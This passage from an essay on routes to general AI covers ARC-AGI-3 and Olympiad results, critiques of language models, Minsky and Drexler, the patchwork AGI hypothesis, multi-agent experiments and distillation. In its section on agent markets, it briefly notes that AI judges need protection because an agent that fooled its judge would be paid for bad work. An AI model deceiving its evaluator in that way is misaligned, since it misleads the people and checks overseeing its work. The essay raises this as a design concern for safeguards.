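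The newer model and the harness both contributed to the higher score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, and that 55-point gain came from the newer model. Memory then raised Astra's score to nearly 100%.

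ARC Prize, which had tested about 500 members of the public, had also expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it solved. With OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra kept notes in an algebraic shorthand it invented for each game, recording where objects were and what each control did.

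ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but doesn't call Astra an AGI. Its definition of AGI requires a system to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, while these games have fixed rules and definite endings. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. His caution is reasonable, since ARC-AGI-3 has nothing like the changing goals, and colleagues who disagree about them, that a new employee has to deal with.

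### Specialists and general models at the Mathematical Olympiad

Mathematics allows a more direct comparison between purpose-built and general systems. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets the world's best school students six problems worth 42 points in total.

In 2024 DeepMind tried the problems with two specialized systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems solved four problems and earned 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

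A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and kept to the contestants' time limit. Neither was a dedicated theorem-prover, though Google had prepared Gemini with a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems.

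Specialists had improved as well, and the general models only matched the best of them. Aristotle, a system that the company Harmonic built to prove theorems in Lean, also solved five of the 2025 problems. The general models' advantage was that nobody had to translate the problems for them, and that similar models could do many other jobs.

The two approaches also had a lot in common. AlphaProof started from a language model and improved it with reinforcement learning like AlphaZero's. By 2025, most general models were trained with closely related methods. AlphaProof could check its proofs in Lean, while the general models relied on less formal checks of their own work.

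Checking mattered for ordinary models too. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already on sale, earned about 31% of the points when the MathArena project tested it on the 2025 problems, too few for a bronze medal. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then built a procedure in which the same model repeatedly checked and corrected its proofs, and they reported that it solved five problems. A weak result from one attempt can therefore be far below what the same network can achieve with such a procedure.

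### Does this support the sufficiency claim?

Transformers can't test the sufficiency claim directly, because they don't run the neocortex's learning algorithm. But they are uniform in the relevant sense, since a typical language model is a stack of dozens of blocks with the same structure, all trained by one rule. The neocortex is less uniform, because its mixture of cells varies from area to area.

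The resemblance to the brain doesn't go much further. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* reports that reproducing the behaviour of one biological neuron takes an artificial network of five to eight layers. Backpropagation, the method that trains these networks, didn't come directly from neuroscience. Language models also have no obvious equivalent of neuromodulators, chemicals that spread widely in the brain and change how whole circuits behave over seconds or minutes.

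The success of transformers does bear on a looser version of the sufficiency claim, that some uniform learner would be enough. Here the evidence is better than critics expected. One network design learned grammar, programming, physics and the rules of unfamiliar games, and its designers didn't give it a separate module for any of them. If general intelligence needed a special circuit for each kind of thought, as one might conclude from Marcus's list of building blocks, a stack of identical blocks should have got stuck much earlier. (The network may still develop specialised circuits during training, just as a uniform cortex would.)

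But today's systems combine a uniform learner with other parts. Developers added reinforcement learning, which supplies rewards, and then tools, memory and procedures for checking answers. These additions have large effects, as the puzzle and Olympiad results show, but most are simple and contain little knowledge about any subject. The program that summarises a long history, for example, works the same way whether the history concerns a game or a contract. In Byrnes's picture, one large learner acquires nearly all the knowledge but needs rewards from outside. The results fit this picture better than they fit either the strict sufficiency claim or a design like Soar, in which engineers specify many separate memories and processes.

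A proponent of pure scale could argue that a much larger text-predictor would not need the additions. Nobody has ruled this out, because companies improve everything else as they increase scale. In March 2026, ARC Prize's website stated that "scaling alone will not produce general intelligence". This forecast will be hard to test while developers have no reason to leave out the additions.

### Are language models a dead end?

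In a 2024 podcast, François Chollet argued that language models were a dead end for AGI and that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years by drawing money away from other ideas (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Results on his own tests have since made this harder to believe. He could still say that pure text-predictors stalled on ARC-AGI-1 and that the later gains came from reinforcement learning and search. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a system like Astra still counts as a language model.

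LeCun has made a mathematical objection. A language model produces one token at a time, and any token might take the answer off course. If this happens with probability *e* at each step, and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of error on each token and can't correct its mistakes, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. But models can correct earlier mistakes, and the correct Olympiad proofs of 2025 would have been practically impossible otherwise. The calculation is a better guide to tasks where mistakes can't be undone, such as sending a payment.

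His other main argument concerns the physical world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes per second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

through the eyes. A large language model trains on roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text alone can't lead to human-level intelligence, because most of what a child knows about objects and space comes from observation and nobody bothers to write it down.

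Counting bytes probably exaggerates the importance of vision. Much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth become generally intelligent without any of it. But they still touch things and move around, so their case doesn't show that text would be enough. The more practical reply is that general-purpose models no longer learn only from text. Developers also train them on images, sound and video, and Google DeepMind has adapted its Gemini models to control robots. PYMNTS reports that one of them, Gemini Robotics 2.5, sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That shows physical competence, but the job is narrow, and a 4% failure rate would be unacceptable in many others. A robot that could cook in a stranger's kitchen would answer LeCun more convincingly. His case would be stronger if models trained to predict text and images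 fell behind ones built like his design, which plans by predicting abstract states of the world.

Marcus's central complaint is that neural networks are unreliable. He argues that they do well near their training data and fail unpredictably away from it, and that scale makes the failures rarer without removing their cause. In 2025 he drew attention to *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested the reasoning models of the time on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 and ten need 1,023. The models solved small versions and failed completely on large ones, even when the researchers gave them the procedure.

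Critics replied that the test required thousands of error-free lines of output, and that the same models could easily write a short program to solve the puzzle for any number of discs. Most people would also slip somewhere in 1,023 moves, but a person who knew the procedure would usually see where they had gone wrong. Marcus is right that an assistant that fails without warning is hard to trust, however high its average score.

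He has long recommended combining neural networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules like those of algebra or a computer program. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* offers some support. Their program AlexNot uses no neural network and searches for the shortest set of rules that explains a puzzle. It solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's competition, it scored 31.5% on the competition's leaderboard, which Case and Danger say is better than either scored alone. General-purpose models have scored far higher on that benchmark without a hand-built symbolic part, though at much greater cost.

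In a way, those models have come to use Marcus's idea without engineers having to build it in. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. Astra wrote a maze-solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' movements. It also compared the programs' predictions with what happened on screen. Marcus can reasonably say that symbols turned out to matter, while his opponents can say that a scaled-up neural network learned when to use them.

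The hardest objection to answer is that these models don't keep learning. Their connections normally stay fixed after training, and further training can cause catastrophic forgetting. In 2024, Sublime listed long-term memory among the requirements for AGI: a system should remember the problems it has met and the solutions it tried, so that it doesn't repeat its mistakes. The usual reply is that a model can keep notes. Astra's results show that this works very well during a game, and a company could let a model search years of its own notes.

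Notes have limits, however. A person can't learn the violin by rereading a diary, and some skills may be just as hard for a machine to put into words. Quanta Magazine describes a proposal by Srikanth Ramaswamy's team at Newcastle University that signals modelled on neuromodulators could help artificial networks learn continuously, but so far this is only a theory. A fair test would give a system an unfamiliar job for six months and compare its work in the last month with its work in the first. Researchers could then delete its notes and repeat the comparison to find out how much the network itself had learned.

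## Can many specialised systems add up to a general one?

General-purpose models have trouble learning after training ends, but a company that needs a new skill can build or buy a separate system that has it and send that system the relevant work. If engineers kept adding such systems, the collection might eventually handle almost anything, even though each system could do only one job. The hard part would then be deciding which system should do what.

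### Minsky's society of agents

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents, and that no agent is intelligent by itself. One of his examples is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder starts three others, Begin, Add and End, but has no information about how to move a hand. Add relies on Find, Get and Put, and Get relies on Grasp and Move. Find has no information about the tower it is helping to build.

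Minsky thought that mental growth depends on new managers as well as new skills. He called this Papert's principle, after his colleague Seymour Papert. Young children who watch someone pour water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one usually say there is now more water. In Minsky's account, the child already has one agent that compares heights and another that compares widths, but the height agent overrides the width agent. An older child has gained a manager above both. When the two agents disagree, the manager yields to an agent that tracks whether anyone added or removed water. The child now answers correctly without having become any better at judging height or width.

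Minsky never built a working version of the whole society, and unlike the designers of cognitive architectures such as Soar, he did not commit to a fixed set of parts. *The Society of Mind* is therefore better evidence that intelligence might come from simple parts than that it actually does.

### Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, applied a similar idea to the AI industry in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that general intelligence could take the form of Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of systems that each perform tasks for people. According to a definition that Sotala (2020) reproduces, a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A service can therefore draw on extensive knowledge, as long as it uses that knowledge in a limited way. Superhuman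 translation would count as a service, even though it would require extensive knowledge of history, engineering and science.

A fixed set of services would fail as soon as someone asked for something new. Drexler gives roughly the following answer in the slides for a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019).

1. AI systems come from research and development.
2. Research and development is itself a set of tasks, such as collecting data, choosing a network design, training the network and testing it.
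3. AI systems can automate tasks, including these.
4. The collection can therefore include the service of developing new services.

In this design, no system has to extend its own abilities. When a hospital needs software to read a new kind of scan, the development service builds it and leaves the older services unchanged. According to the slides, the comprehensive range of services (the "C" in CAIS) provides the generality that the "G" in AGI refers to.

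If a service could build a competent system for any task, many people would call it an AGI. Drexler doesn't deny this, and one heading in his report equates general intelligence with the general ability to develop new capabilities. He mainly argues that engineers could organise general intelligence without relying on a single agent that rewrites itself and pursues its own goals.

The collection also needs a way to match each job to a service. Drexler suggested describing both as vectors. Suppose the first number in each vector measures how much a job or service involves language, and the second how much it involves law. Translating a contract might be (0.8, 0.6). A translator of novels is (1, 0), a program that drafts contracts is (0, 1) and a legal translator is (0.7, 0.7). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.98, so the job goes to the legal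 translator. A real system would learn vectors of hundreds of numbers from data. The best match may still be a poor one, so the system would have to detect when it needs a new service.

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single technology, the language model, could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also conceded that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that one broad agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He still thought the services picture described the industry well, because companies adapt general models to particular jobs through extra training and instructions. In his words, "Generality facilitates specialization." That may be true, but it means the general system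 comes first and the specialists are made from it, which is the reverse of the order the combination route assumes.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Drexler imagined developers deliberately expanding a set of services, but general ability might also appear without anyone planning it. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. The paper suggests that the ability to do everything people do could first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which has it alone. An agent here is an AI system that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code.

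In one example, four AI agents produce a report on a company's finances. Agent A coordinates the work, assigning agent B to find market news and company filings, agent C to extract figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D to write code that looks for trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

Tomašev and colleagues say the group has an ability that no member has, but that is only because each agent has different tools. A single general-purpose model with a search engine, a document reader and somewhere to run code could do the whole job. Their economic argument is better. The most powerful models cost too much for most tasks, so buyers often choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and this encourages developers to offer many specialised agents.

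For these agents to work as a network, they have to find, hire and check one another.

- **Finding.** An agent needs a directory of other agents and a common format for messages. Developers already have standards for this. The Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents exchange messages and tasks.
- **Hiring.** An agent can ask another for help directly or buy its services in a market. A "smart contract", a program that carries out an agreement automatically, could set the price, limit the computing power the hired agent may use and forbid access to certain data. It would release the payment only if the work passed a check.
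- **Checking.** Each agent would have an unforgeable digital identity, which the market would link to its legal owner, and a record of past performance. Before taking on high-stakes work, it would deposit a bond and lose it if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. A simple program can check that a report arrived but not whether it is any good, so an AI judge would give a pass or fail.

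The message standards exist, but most of the hiring and checking rules are proposals for a controlled market. The judges would also need protection, because an agent that could fool its judge would get paid for bad work.

Whether agents combine depends on transaction costs, which are the costs of finding another agent, explaining the job, arranging payment and checking the result. Suppose a general agent can do a job for $1.00 and a specialist can do it for $0.60. If transaction costs add $0.50, the specialist's total is $1.10 and the general agent keeps the job. If they add only $0.10, the total is $0.70 and the specialist gets it. A project with ten hand-offs incurs these costs ten times, so high transaction costs rule out complicated projects first.

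Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect the network to stay sparse while these costs are high. If common standards brought them close to zero, companies might adopt agents so quickly that general ability appeared before anyone had safeguards ready. This is plausible, but while low transaction costs may be necessary for a patchwork AGI, they aren't sufficient, because handing off tasks can only combine skills that some agent already has. If no agent can plan a clinical trial, making it easier to delegate the task won't help.

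The change could be gradual, as the network accumulates skills, or sudden, if someone introduces a much better orchestrator. The network might not need a central orchestrator, because agents could borrow or buy skills from each other directly. People could also fill some gaps. If they did only narrow jobs, such as physical work, while the agents set the goals and coordinated everything, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

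No company would announce the launch of such a system, so observers would need another way to notice it. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups of agents that regularly solve a wide enough range of tasks that no member could solve alone. A fair test would give each agent working alone the same tools and computing power as the group. Otherwise, a group that only had more resources could look like a new form of intelligence.

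### An archipelago of experts

Some of the disagreement about this route is about whether a collection of specialists would count as general. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued in 2025 that it would not. They think intelligence means doing "more with less" by applying one compact idea to many problems. Their example is the inverse-square law. Gravity, electric force and the intensity of sound from a small source all fall to a quarter when the distance doubles, so someone who understands the law in one case can reuse it in the others. In their view, a huge assembly of separate calculators could give all the same answers and still lack intelligence.

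The philosopher Daniel Kilov replies in *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) that most human thinking would fail this test. He cites a 1980 study in which Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. When they read the story as part of what they thought was a memory task, only 3 out of 15 found the solution. In another experiment in the study, participants were told to use the story as a hint, and all of them found it.

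Experts also do surprisingly badly outside their specialities. Neurologists are poor at diagnosing heart conditions. Radiologists, who search images for a living, are no better than other people at *Where's Waldo?* puzzles. When researchers changed the rules of bridge arbitrarily, better players had more trouble adapting than weaker ones. Kilov concludes that human expertise is a collection of narrow skills, so an "archipelago" of millions of specialised modules should count as general intelligence too, even if the modules share no principles.

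He also suggests that some great scientists may seem to have a general gift for discovery when they have simply been lucky. He says that if 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about ten will get 15 or more heads. The correct number is about 207, which strengthens his point, but the analogy doesn't show how much of any scientist's success came from luck.

Kilov's evidence shows that people rarely carry an idea from one field to another without help. It doesn't show that they lack general intelligence, because a neurologist can retrain as a cardiologist. A fixed set of modules could not do that unless someone added a cardiology module. The results with the hint also suggest that people could use the analogy but had trouble noticing that it applied. In an archipelago, something has to notice which island suits each problem and send the problem there. Kilov says little about what would do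 this, beyond mentioning "tenuous bridges" between the islands.

### Societies of specialised models

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) describe these connections in much more detail in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*. They want to replace giant general models with "societies" of small language models, each an expert in one domain. They propose this mainly to save energy, since a small model uses far less to answer a question and might even run on a phone.

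Each specialist would learn from a structured description of its field, such as a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts like "disease A damages organ B" and "drug C is unsafe when organ B is damaged". A path through the graph links these facts into a reasoning problem, such as whether a patient with disease A can take drug C, and supplies the answer. Developers can generate thousands of such problems automatically and reward the model for following the right path as well as for reaching the right answer.

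Belova and colleagues describe an experiment in which a medical model with 14 billion parameters, trained on paths of one to three links, handled questions that needed four or five. On the hardest questions, it beat much larger general models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. This is good evidence that a small specialist can reason well in its own field, but the experiment did not test a society of specialists.

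The society itself would have four stages.

1. An orchestrator, which is also a small language model, interprets the request and asks for any missing information.
2. It splits the request into parts and decides which specialists to use and in what order. For a patient with diabetic kidney disease, the specialist on drugs may have to wait for an assessment of the kidneys.
3. The specialists work on their parts and consult one another.
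4. A final stage combines their answers, looks for contradictions and checks the result against clinical guidelines, physical laws or a formal proof system, depending on the subject.

Developers could add a specialist in a rare disease without retraining the others, but the orchestrator would still have to learn when to use it. Belova and colleagues expect that as such a society grows, it will approach the breadth of AGI, and they think this would make a single general model unnecessary.

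### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) also favour specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. But they argue that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality, which they call a myth, and aim for speed of adaptation instead. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can learn useful tasks that people can't.

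Suppose two systems learn to diagnose a disease with 95% accuracy, but the first needs 50 examples and the second 5,000. They would score equally on a test of final ability, but the first would score higher on a test of adaptation. Testing adaptation avoids testing a system on every possible job, but someone still has to choose which new tasks to use. Goldfeder and colleagues limit SAI to tasks that have "utility" and leave others to define utility.

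One argument against generality relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is better than every other on average across all possible problems. Suppose a program has seen the binary digits 0, 0 and must predict the next. Among all possible sequences, as many continue with 0 as with 1, so every method will be right half the time on average. A method can do better only if it is built on assumptions about the sequences it will be given.

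The theorem is correct, but it has limited relevance to AGI because most of the problems it covers have no pattern, like predicting random digits, and nobody needs an AI to solve them. The theorem allows for a system that learns everything people care about, even though no system can be the best at every problem.

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument about resources is more practical. A system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably be worse at folding proteins than one that puts all its computing power into proteins. Training on several tasks can also cause "negative transfer", where learning one task makes the network worse at another. However, they acknowledge that such training can help when the tasks have something in common. Physics and engineering overlap much more than folding proteins and folding laundry do, so how much combining tasks hurts performance depends on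 which tasks they are.

The three proposals differ most in how they would deal with an unfamiliar task.

| Proposal | Where breadth comes from | What happens when no specialist fits |
|---|---|---|
| Kilov's archipelago | a very large number of separate modules | not specified |
| Belova and colleagues' societies | specialists, an orchestrator and a checking stage | developers add a specialist, and the orchestrator learns when to use it |
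| Goldfeder and colleagues' SAI | fast learning | the system learns the task |

Only SAI is defined mainly by the ability to learn new tasks. This makes it closer than an archipelago of specialised systems to what Goertzel and Legg originally meant by AGI, even though SAI's supporters reject the word "general".

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

LeCun had already argued publicly that human intelligence isn't general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he used this phrase on a podcast in December 2025. He said people only seem general to themselves, and gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't remember and search enough possible moves.

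Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat, but argued that the brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can calculate anything computable if it has enough time and memory. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

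Goldfeder and colleagues answer that brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Arithmetic supports this claim. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer based on 100 yes-or-no facts has to cover 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. If the rule has no pattern, learning it requires memorising the answer for every combination, which no brain could do.

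Both sides have a point, but neither standard of generality helps much. Hassabis's comparison with a Turing machine would make a 1980s home computer as general as a brain, because with unlimited memory it could also compute anything computable. LeCun's standard would exclude every finite system, including any AI people might build. Hassabis's remark about hunter-gatherers is more useful. People have learned calculus, surgery and how to fly aircraft, although evolution didn't prepare them specifically for any of these, and most definitions of AGI require this kind of breadth.

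The exchange did little to settle the matter. In May 2026, The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* contrasted the two men's views again. It also quoted Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme and took a more moderate position. He said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

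### How errors build up

A team of specialists can fail in two ways at each step. The orchestrator can choose the wrong specialist, or the right specialist can make a mistake. Suppose a task has ten steps, the orchestrator chooses correctly 97% of the time, and the specialist then does the step correctly 98% of the time. If every step has to succeed and errors are independent, the chance of completing the task is

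(0.97 × 0.98)¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So a team that gets about 95% of its steps right still fails at four tasks out of ten.

Now suppose a general model does each step itself and gets it right 96% of the time. It makes twice as many mistakes as the specialists, but it avoids routing errors. Its chance of completing the task is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, which is higher than the team's. Specialists are worth using only if their greater accuracy more than makes up for the routing errors.

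Checking can raise the team's chance of success from 60% to about 89% if a reviewer catches 80% of failed steps, never rejects a correct one, and sends each failure it catches back for a second attempt with the same odds. Three reviewers who each miss one mistake in ten, independently of each other, will all miss the same mistake only once in a thousand times. Extra reviewers may add less if they are copies of one model, because they may all miss the same mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in copies because they are less likely to work at cross purposes, whereas Belova and colleagues prefer different models because they are less likely to share a blind spot.

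Better routing and checking can't help with a step that no specialist covers. The task then has no chance of success, however good the other nine steps are. Real work often contains such steps. A team of specialist systems that can book flights, translate letters and draft contracts may still fail to organise a conference if the venue floods and none of them can deal with that.

### Does the orchestrator have to be general?

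If the orchestrator has to understand every subject, the combination route has only moved the problem of general intelligence into one component. How much it has to understand depends on the job. Sending a French translation request to a translator takes very little intelligence. Working out why a factory's output has fallen takes much more, because the cause might be a worn part, a bad supplier or a new shift pattern, and the orchestrator has to think of these possibilities before it can consult a specialist about them. If two specialists disagree, it also has to decide which one to believe, or at least how to find out which is right.

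Belova and colleagues seem to accept part of this. In their introduction, they call the orchestrator a small "general-purpose" model, and later they describe one trained on a whole field, such as medicine or physics. A medical orchestrator would be enough for a hospital, but a society that covered every field would need something above the medical and physics orchestrators to choose between them.

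An experiment from late 2025 shows that the orchestrator can be smaller and less capable than the models it manages. Hongjin Su and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong used reinforcement learning to train an eight-billion-parameter model to choose when to use various tools and other models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the system scored 37.1%, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and cost less to run. But GPT-5 was one of the models it could use, so the result doesn't show that a small model can produce general ability from narrow parts.

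A market could spread orchestration across many agents, so no single agent would need to understand the whole task. Prices and reputations would carry some of the information, as they do in a human economy. But markets work because buyers know roughly what they want and can tell whether they got it. In an economy of narrow agents, people might have to make those judgements, at least at first.

### Do teams of agents beat single agents?

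Most experiments on this question use teams of general-purpose models with different instructions or tools, so they show more about the benefits and drawbacks of dividing up work than about combining narrow systems.

In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 gave parts of a question to several helpers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On the company's own test, the system outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. It was especially good at broad searches, such as finding the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, because the helpers could search at the same time.

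Anthropic's single agents typically used about four times as many tokens (units of text) as an ordinary chat, while its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. On a separate test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from doing more work rather than from dividing it up. Anthropic also warned that teams were less suited to tasks with many dependencies between their parts, including most programming.

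In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT ran a more controlled comparison of 180 combinations of models, team structures and tasks, keeping the tools, instructions and token budgets as similar as possible. The results depended heavily on the task.

- In financial analysis, where agents could study different parts of a company separately, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent.
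- In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.
- When a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding others usually brought little benefit or made things worse.

Team structure also mattered. By the study's measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and nobody checked their results, but 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked them. This supports Belova and colleagues' decision to include a checking stage. The 45% threshold is a bigger problem for the patchwork hypothesis, because it suggests that teams become less useful as individual models improve. The threshold comes from only four sets of tasks, though, and there may always be harder tasks on which a team helps.

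Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela went further in 2026 by giving single agents and teams the same number of tokens for reasoning. On questions that required several linked facts, single agents did as well as teams or better. They explained this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If an agent reads a document *X* and passes on a summary *M*, then the summary can't contain more information about the answer *Y* than the document did:

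I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *X*)

Here I is the amount of information that one thing gives about another. Each hand-off can therefore lose information but never add any. A team can still do better than a single agent that can't make good use of everything in a very long document, because a short summary may be easier to work with even though it contains less.

In another study from 2026, Xiaoxiao Li turned the members of a team into written "skills" that a single agent could choose from. The single agent used far fewer tokens than the team and was about as accurate. But its choices became much less reliable once the number of skills passed a certain point, especially when several skills were similar. Organising the skills into groups helped. Choosing among the millions of modules in Kilov's archipelago would be much harder than anything in these experiments.

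### Turning specialists into one model

Developers can also use specialists to train a general model and then run only the general model. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described how it did this in its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2.

1. The company started with one general model that had already learned to predict text.
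2. It made several copies and used reinforcement learning to turn each into a specialist. The six specialised domains were mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, programming as an agent and searching as an agent.
3. The specialists produced examples of good work in their own domains.
4. DeepSeek trained a single model on all these examples. It came out only slightly worse than the specialists.
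5. A final round of reinforcement learning, which mixed reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences, effectively closed the gap. DeepSeek mixed them because training on one after another could have made the model forget earlier skills.

The finished model doesn't need an orchestrator to choose between the six specialists, so it avoids the routing errors in the sum above. It can also use mathematics and programming in the same line of reasoning without passing a summary between systems.

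Xiaomi used a different method for its MiMo-V2-Flash model, which came out the same month. Instead of copying finished examples, the student writes its own answer, and a specialist scores every token. The score is roughly

ln(probability the teacher gives the token) − ln(probability the student gave it)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is about −1.4, and training makes it less likely. The student therefore gets feedback on its own mistakes, which a collection of perfect examples might never include.

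These cases weaken the argument that a general model must be much worse than specialists, at least for tasks involving text and code. But they don't show narrow systems becoming general. DeepSeek's specialists began as copies of a model that could already discuss almost any subject, and each kept much of that breadth. Nobody has shown that the same method would work with specialists that had never been general, such as a chess network and a program that reads heart scans.

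The boundary between one model and many is also not always clear. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a "mixture of experts", a network with many smaller parts, only a few of which are active for each token. Goldfeder and colleagues take such designs as a sign that even general models have to specialise internally. But these "experts" are trained together, often divide the work in ways that don't match human subjects, and can't do anything useful alone, so they are more like Minsky's agents than a team of human specialists.

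Some specialised systems would be hard to absorb in this way. AlphaFold predicts the positions of atoms, and a language model that tried to do the same by writing out coordinates would probably do it badly and use a lot of computation. Belova and colleagues suggest that an agent should call AlphaFold as a tool instead. A general-purpose model can already decide when it needs a protein's structure, run the specialised system and interpret the result. The specialised system adds an ability the general model lacks, but the general model still has to recognise that the problem is about proteins.

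## Do commercial narrow products bring general AI nearer?

Most AI that companies sold before 2020 did one job, such as filtering spam, planning routes or recommending films. Kurzweil and Goertzel disagreed about whether selling such products leads towards general intelligence. In 2002 Kurzweil wrote that narrow products were "gradually becoming less narrow" and that strong AI would be their culmination. If he was right, nobody needs to aim for a general system, because customers will keep paying for products that do a little more than the last ones.

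Goertzel was less confident. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, he described one future in which narrow research reaches AGI, but perhaps only after hundreds of years, and another in which narrow systems keep succeeding in their own fields without getting any closer to general intelligence.

Goertzel's alternative was to work on AGI directly. Proulx describes one way he hoped to do this: developers would release talking parrots into the online world Second Life, with a program for learning language and a built-in motive to use it correctly, and thousands of players would teach them. Goertzel thought this might produce results sooner than Kurzweil's route, which relied on scanning human brains. But Goertzel (2007) complained of "distressingly little research" on systems that reflect on themselves and learn creatively. He thought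 this was because narrow AI is easier in practice.

### How the two predictions turned out

Goertzel's own route has done badly so far. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and in 2009 he told an audience that he had seven years left, according to The New Atlantis (2009). The ten-year forecast depended on people really trying. Neither virtual pets nor OpenCog had led to AGI by 2016. Goertzel can fairly say that few people tried and that they had little money, so the missed date doesn't tell us much about his methods.

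Direct research has a much better record if it includes everyone who set out to build AGI. The founders of DeepMind (2010) and OpenAI (2015) had that goal, and their companies built many of the broadest systems so far. These companies relied far more on learning from data, and far less on hand-designed parts, than Goertzel did.

Kurzweil's prediction was also fairly accurate, though products didn't broaden in the way he described. In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French, a narrow commercial task. Other researchers then used the same design for general-purpose language models. So work on a narrow product can lead to a general method.

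The products rarely grew into anything general. Amazon launched its voice assistant Alexa in 2014, and outside developers added tens of thousands of separate "skills", but Alexa still couldn't hold much of a conversation. The version Amazon released in 2025 was more capable and less narrow because Amazon had rebuilt the assistant around large language models, which are general models. Goertzel's dead end describes many individual products well, but his "hundreds of years" now looks much too slow for the field as a whole.

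### Money, chips and data

Narrow products can still help general AI indirectly, most obviously by funding it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, and in the same year another part of Google wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Google earned most of its money from search advertising, which uses narrow AI to predict what people will click on. Those profits helped pay for AlphaZero and MuZero, neither of which had to earn anything.

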